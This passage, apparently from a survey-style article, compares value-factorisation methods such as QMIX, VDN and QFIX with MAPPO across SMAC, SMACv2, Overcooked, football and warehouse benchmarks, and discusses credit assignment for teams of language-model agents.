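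Newer papers used SMAC's easy maps less often. By 2021, the best published win rates were at or near 100% on most of the popular maps, which left little room for a better method to score higher. Some researchers responded by making harder maps. For example, *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extends VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average, and tests these versions on all of SMAC's super hard maps and six new "Ultra Hard" maps. New maps can show differences between methods again, but older methods have no published scores on them, so researchers who propose a new method must also train and tune the older ones for comparison.

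## Comparisons on randomised battles and other cooperative tasks

On most of the original SMAC maps, VDN matched QMIX once both had good training settings, and a team could win many of the maps by following a fixed sequence of actions. SMACv2 gives each battle new unit types and starting positions, so the global state contains information that can't be inferred from the time step alone. If conditioning the mixing weights on the state helps, the benefit should be easier to see on SMACv2. Tasks outside StarCraft differ in other ways that affect credit assignment, such as how often the team earns a reward and whether agents have to act at the same moment.

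### QMIX against MAPPO

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO on SMACv2 for 10 million time steps, with three runs per scenario. They used Hu and colleagues' QMIX code, which had already done well on SMAC. They report the results as learning curves rather than a table of scores.

| Group of scenarios | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Equal teams of 5, 10 or 20 | Roughly even win rates, with no clear change as teams grow |
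| 10 against 11 | Low win rates |
| 20 against 23 | Very low win rates |
| Zerg | Harder than Protoss and Terran for every algorithm |
| Protoss, 20 against 20 and 10 against 11 | QMIX far ahead of MAPPO |

Outside those two Protoss scenarios, QMIX and MAPPO reached similar final performance, though QMIX needed fewer battles to reach it. MAPPO was still improving at the end of training in several of the larger scenarios, so a longer run might have changed the order.

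Team size affects learning far less than being outnumbered does. The curves don't show a team of 20 learning more slowly than a team of five, even though the noise in a shared reward grows with the number of agents. One possible reason is that the agents share a network, and a larger team gives it more experience per battle.

The Zerg scenarios include Banelings, which explode and also damage nearby allies. Ellis and colleagues suggest this gives units a reason to spread out. When there are many Banelings, agents learn to hide in the corners and wait for the enemy Banelings to explode first, so SMACv2 keeps Banelings rare.

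The comparison with MAPPO isn't entirely even. Ellis and colleagues tried a reasonably balanced number of settings, with six combinations for QMIX and nine for MAPPO, but they left out the changes to SMAC's observations and state that Yu and colleagues had recommended. On the harder SMAC maps, MAPPO did worse when its critic received only the global state, so some of QMIX's lead may come from a weaker input to MAPPO's critic.

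### Newer scores point the other way

*MAGIC* (2026) reports the opposite order for five Protoss units against five. Over five runs, QMIX won 36.8% of battles and MAPPO 47.5%, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 5.8 points. The difference is about three times its standard error. MAPPO also had the higher average win rate over training, 22.3% against 15.4%, so QMIX didn't have its usual early advantage. The paper's new method won 66.5%.

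These scores are hard to compare with older ones. On corridor, *MAGIC* reports 48% for QMIX and 55% for MAPPO, whereas Yu and colleagues had reached 84% and 100%. Both baselines evidently performed further below their best in *MAGIC*, whether because of shorter training or weaker settings, and the same is probably true of the Protoss battle. The results support a ranking under the paper's own conditions, but 36.8% is a poor estimate of what QMIX can achieve on SMACv2.

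Zhao and Xie's two factorised baselines allow a more direct comparison between a plain sum and a learned mixer. The table gives average win rates in percent. Training lasted 3 million steps on 25m, where two teams of 25 Marines fight each other, and 8 million on the other three Marine maps.

| Battle | Plain sum (PPO-Sum) | Learned mixer (PPO-Mix) | No factorisation (MAPPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25m | 68.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 |
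| 5m_vs_6m | 67.0 | 24.5 | 75.2 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 66.0 | 57.0 | 94.5 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 69.0 | 22.4 | 87.0 |

The sum beat the mixer on all four maps, and by more than 40 points on three of them. Every ally on these maps is a Marine, and a sum treats identical units identically from the start, whereas a mixer has to learn to. In the SMACv2 battle with ten Protoss units a side, where unit types vary, the mixer beat the sum by seven points. We would expect this if learned weights are more useful when units differ, but a gap of that size in one scenario is weak evidence. MAPPO beat both methods on the Marine maps, so factorising the critic brought no benefit there.

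### Nine scenarios with QFIX

The most detailed test of factorised methods on SMACv2 comes from Baisero and colleagues, who compared VDN, QMIX and QPLEX with three versions of QFIX. They ran each method five times in each of nine scenarios, which combine the three races with equal teams of 5, 10 and 20 units. Each run took between 5 and 20 hours, and running them all one after another would take roughly 135 days. This helps explain why researchers rarely do more than five runs per method in each scenario.

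All three QFIX versions use the additive form. QFIX-sum builds on VDN, and QFIX-mono builds on QMIX. QFIX-lin also builds on VDN but gives each agent's advantage its own weight, much as QPLEX does.

VDN was not competitive overall by average return. QMIX sometimes learned quickly at first, but it ended below the better methods in six of the nine scenarios: all three Terran, two Zerg and one Protoss. These six were split evenly between teams of five, ten and 20, so team size doesn't explain where QMIX fell short.

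QPLEX was among the best in four scenarios, including those with 20 units a side for all three races. It lagged in three others and became unstable in the remaining two, Zerg with five units and Terran with ten. The QFIX versions roughly matched QPLEX's best performance without collapsing. They stayed at least slightly ahead even when the top and bottom quarters of the results were dropped, which removes most of QPLEX's failed runs.

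Baisero and colleagues also estimated the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method would beat a randomly chosen run of another, averaged over training. Only QFIX-sum had a probability reliably above one half against every other method.

The size of the mixing network doesn't account for this. The table gives the number of parameters in the Protoss scenarios, in thousands.

| Method | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 | 20 against 20 |
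|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QMIX | 38 | 83 | 201 |
| QPLEX | 135 | 326 | 882 |
| QFIX-sum | 20 | 50 | 138 |
| QFIX-lin | 21 | 51 | 140 |
| QFIX-mono | 54 | 180 | 743 |

QFIX-sum and QFIX-lin have smaller mixers than QMIX, but QFIX-mono's is larger because it contains a QMIX mixer. Baisero and colleagues built a reduced version of QFIX-mono with 29,000 parameters for the smallest Protoss battle, and it did as well as the full version.

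### Why VDN seems to fall behind

VDN appears to do worse here than on retuned SMAC. Part of the change comes from the measure. Hu and colleagues compared win rates, whereas the main results of Baisero and colleagues are returns, because returns are what the methods learn to maximise. The two measures rank the older methods differently over all nine scenarios:

- By final return, QPLEX comes first, QMIX second and VDN last.
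- By final win rate, VDN and QMIX are about equal and QPLEX is last.

VDN still performs about as well as QMIX on the measure used for SMAC, even though the battles now vary and QMIX's mixer receives information about how they vary. This is some of the strongest evidence against the idea that state-conditioned mixing is responsible for winning battles.

Teams also earn reward for damage in battles they lose, so VDN's lower return could simply mean that its teams do less damage before losing.

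VDN trails QFIX-sum on both measures overall, plausibly because the battles are randomised. Two battles can look the same to every agent but differ in value because of enemies out of sight. This adds errors that a state-dependent bias could remove. The original SMAC has fewer such errors because each scenario always starts the same way.

Unequal tuning is a less convincing explanation, though it can't be ruled out. The baselines used settings that the code's maintainers had already optimised, and the QFIX versions reused them, which should favour the baselines. But nobody searched for VDN's best settings on these nine scenarios, and settings don't always carry over. Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX did best on SMACv2 when long learning targets had less weight than on SMAC. In SMAClite, retuning recovered most of the performance QMIX had lost without the state, and a search for VDN might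 likewise narrow its gap to QFIX.

### Does it matter how the error reaches the agents?

Comparing the three versions of QFIX incidentally tests this question, because QFIX-sum and QFIX-lin send every agent the same error, as VDN does, while QFIX-mono scales each agent's error, as QMIX does.

The QFIX variants performed similarly on SMACv2. With five Terran units, QFIX-sum had a slightly higher return than QFIX-mono but a slightly lower win rate. QFIX-lin, which gives each agent its own weight, did no better than QFIX-sum, which uses one weight for the whole team. Once the team value was flexible enough, neither weighting agents separately in the prediction nor scaling the error separately for each agent made a visible difference.

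QFIX-sum also did better overall than QMIX, which does scale each agent's error. Five runs per scenario may be too few to detect a small benefit from such scaling, but a large one should have shown up.

### Cooking in full view

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and try to complete as many meals as possible. Baisero and colleagues tested five kitchen layouts with 20 runs each, using independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX as baselines. QMIX performed poorly in several layouts, even compared with VDN. In every layout, at least one version of QFIX performed best, and its lead over the baselines was statistically significant in four of the five.

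Each cook's observation contains the same information as the global state, which removes one of the main reasons for a state-conditioned mixer. If the mixer multiplies a utility by a weight $w_a(s)$, an agent that sees $s$ can learn the product itself:

$$w_a(s)\,Q_a(s,u^a) = Q'_a(s,u^a)$$

In that case, a weighted sum with state-dependent weights can represent only functions that VDN can also represent. QMIX's nonlinear mixer can still help, but only if the value of one cook's action depends on what the other does at that moment. Baisero and colleagues point out that coordination helps in these kitchens but isn't strictly necessary, since two cooks who act fairly independently can still finish meals. They think this is why simple methods such as VDN do well.

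In the three hardest layouts, QFIX-mono beat both the baselines and the other QFIX versions, even though QMIX, which it builds on, had done poorly. Errors in QFIX-mono still pass to the agents through a QMIX mixer, so the way QMIX distributes errors can't fully explain QMIX's poor results. QMIX's restriction on the team value is a more likely cause. An extra term in QFIX's loss may also have helped. It applied during the first tenth of training and kept the added network's effect small until the base had learned something.

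### Football, foraging and the warehouse

QMIX falls furthest behind in Google Research Football. Luo and colleagues report success rates for six practice drills in which a team attacks a goal against scripted opponents. Their table includes CDS, which combines a factorised value function with a reward for agents that behave differently from their teammates.

| Drill | QMIX | CDS | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
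| Three attackers against one defender | 8% | 77% | 88% |
| Counter-attack, easy | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Counter-attack, hard | 3% | 58% | 77% |
| Corner kick | 16% | 4% | 66% |
| Pass and shoot | 8% | 94% | 95% |
| Run, pass and shoot | 8% | 62% | 77% |

Hidden information probably doesn't explain QMIX's difficulty with football, because Ellis and colleagues describe the benchmark as fully observable. Factorisation doesn't rule out success either, since CDS, which also factorises, solved the passing drill almost as often as MAPPO. CDS rewards varied behaviour, which suggests that QMIX's difficulty is at least partly due to poor exploration. A random sequence of passes and runs seldom ends in a goal. But CDS did worse than QMIX on the corner kick, so more varied behaviour isn't always enough. The scores for QMIX and MAPPO probably come from the 2021 paper by Yu and colleagues, as those on SMAC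 seem to, so they don't reflect later improvements in tuning QMIX.

Papoudakis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two grid worlds, which were part of their comparison of nine algorithms. In level-based foraging, several agents must lift some of the food items together. VDN and QMIX did well on small grids but fell far behind the best policy-gradient methods on the largest ones, where agents have to travel further before earning a reward. In the multi-robot warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves and earn a reward only on delivery. VDN and QMIX learned almost nothing there, while MAPPO did best.

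Independent Q-learning also failed in the warehouse, and since it has no mixer, its failure can't be due to mixing. The Q-learning methods explore by occasionally replacing a single action with a random one, which rarely produces the long sequence of actions that a delivery requires. They also had only a tenth as many training steps as MAPPO, which may have hurt them more here than elsewhere because the old data they reuse contained so few rewards. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that value decomposition needs fairly dense rewards to learn how to split the team value.

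SMAC rewards every point of damage, so its agents get feedback within seconds of first contact. This may be one reason QMIX became a standard method on SMAC but not on warehouse tasks.

Tasks that require agents to act simultaneously pose a separate difficulty. QMIX can handle tasks where two agents earn more together than apart, as in the game with rewards of 0, 1 and 8. It fails more often when agents are penalised for acting without a partner, as in the predator-prey task that it never solved. Foraging falls between these two cases, because an agent that tries to lift a heavy item alone wastes time but may lose nothing else.

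### Information that only training can see

A mixer that uses the global state can make training more accurate, but during a battle it can't give an agent information about what a teammate has seen. Bae and colleagues address this limit with LMAC, which keeps QMIX as the learner but feeds messages from teammates into each agent's network.

A language model designs the messages before training and isn't needed while the agents play. It reads a description of the task and of every number in the state and the observations, then writes a program that selects what each agent should send. A separate network then tries to reconstruct the global state from one agent's history, once with the messages and once without. The language model revises the program twice, first to supply missing information and then to even out the information available to different agents.

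In the StarCraft task where only a scout sees the enemy, LMAC's agents could locate the enemy more accurately after 2 million steps than agents using earlier communication methods. The estimates were inaccurate even when every agent shared its full observation, which Bae and colleagues attribute to redundant information. They report that LMAC substantially outperformed the earlier methods across StarCraft, foraging and football tasks.

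These gains come from giving the agents information that QMIX's mixer already received, but the agents can then no longer act on their local histories alone.

### An objection from teams of language models

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* that methods such as QMIX rely on monotonicity or factorisation assumptions that are hard to justify for language-model agents, which exchange text, because a message can have "non-monotone and highly context-dependent effects". A hint that helps one solver may mislead another, and a long derivation may help on a hard problem but distract on an easy one.

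Their alternative, CCPO, computes credit directly. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. To find the Thinker's credit, the training program also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's text:

$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker earns 1 when only the joint answer is correct, −1 when only the Solver's solo answer is correct, and 0 when both or neither are. This is a difference reward in which the Thinker's default action is to say nothing. The Solver needs a different rule because without the Solver there would be no answer to score, so its signal combines the results of the joint and solo attempts.

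The solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of the Thinker's learning step. The subtraction reduces noise only if the solo result is a better baseline than zero, and Li, Tian and colleagues don't assume it always is.

The main experiments compared CCPO with giving both agents the same reward, using teams built on four language models and trained to solve mathematics problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, CCPO raised accuracy for every model, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Across all five problem sets, it scored higher in 13 of the 18 reported comparisons. With a different training algorithm and other teams, it scored higher in seven of 15 comparisons, lower in five and the same in three.

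These differences are small. At an accuracy of 60%, a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, and each score comes from a single training run. CCPO also needs extra answers and checks during training, and the experiments don't give training with a shared reward the same computing budget. The results mildly favour individual credit over a shared reward. They don't directly test monotonic mixing, because none of the experiments trains a team with QMIX or any other factorised method.

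The objection is also weaker for this team than it sounds. The monotonicity constraint requires that an agent can rank its own actions, given its history, without knowing what its teammates choose at the same moment. It doesn't require that longer or more frequent messages help. The Thinker and the Solver take turns, so the Solver has nothing to choose while the Thinker writes, and it has the Thinker's text in its history by the time it answers. Because only one agent chooses at each step, its utilities can rank every option correctly, and the constraint doesn't exclude anything important.

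The monotonic constraint could exclude more in a team whose members choose simultaneously. Suppose two agents each decide whether to work alone or exchange drafts. As in the earlier game, the rewards could be 2 if both work alone, 1 if only one tries to exchange, and 8 if both exchange. A monotonic mixer can't fully represent these rewards, though QMIX can still find the best joint choice. In Agent Q-Mix, by Jiang and colleagues, agents make this general kind of choice when they select how to communicate.

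A more basic obstacle is the number of possible messages. QMIX needs a utility for each action an agent could take, and no agent can list every paragraph it might write. Treating each word as an action makes the list manageable but turns one message into hundreds of steps, which makes assigning credit over time the harder problem. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by giving their agents six ways of communicating to choose from, and Li, Yu and colleagues apply their mixer to the choice of communication partners rather than to the text. CCPO scores a whole message at once, which is a practical reason to prefer it for training what agents write, whether or not the effects of their messages are monotonic.
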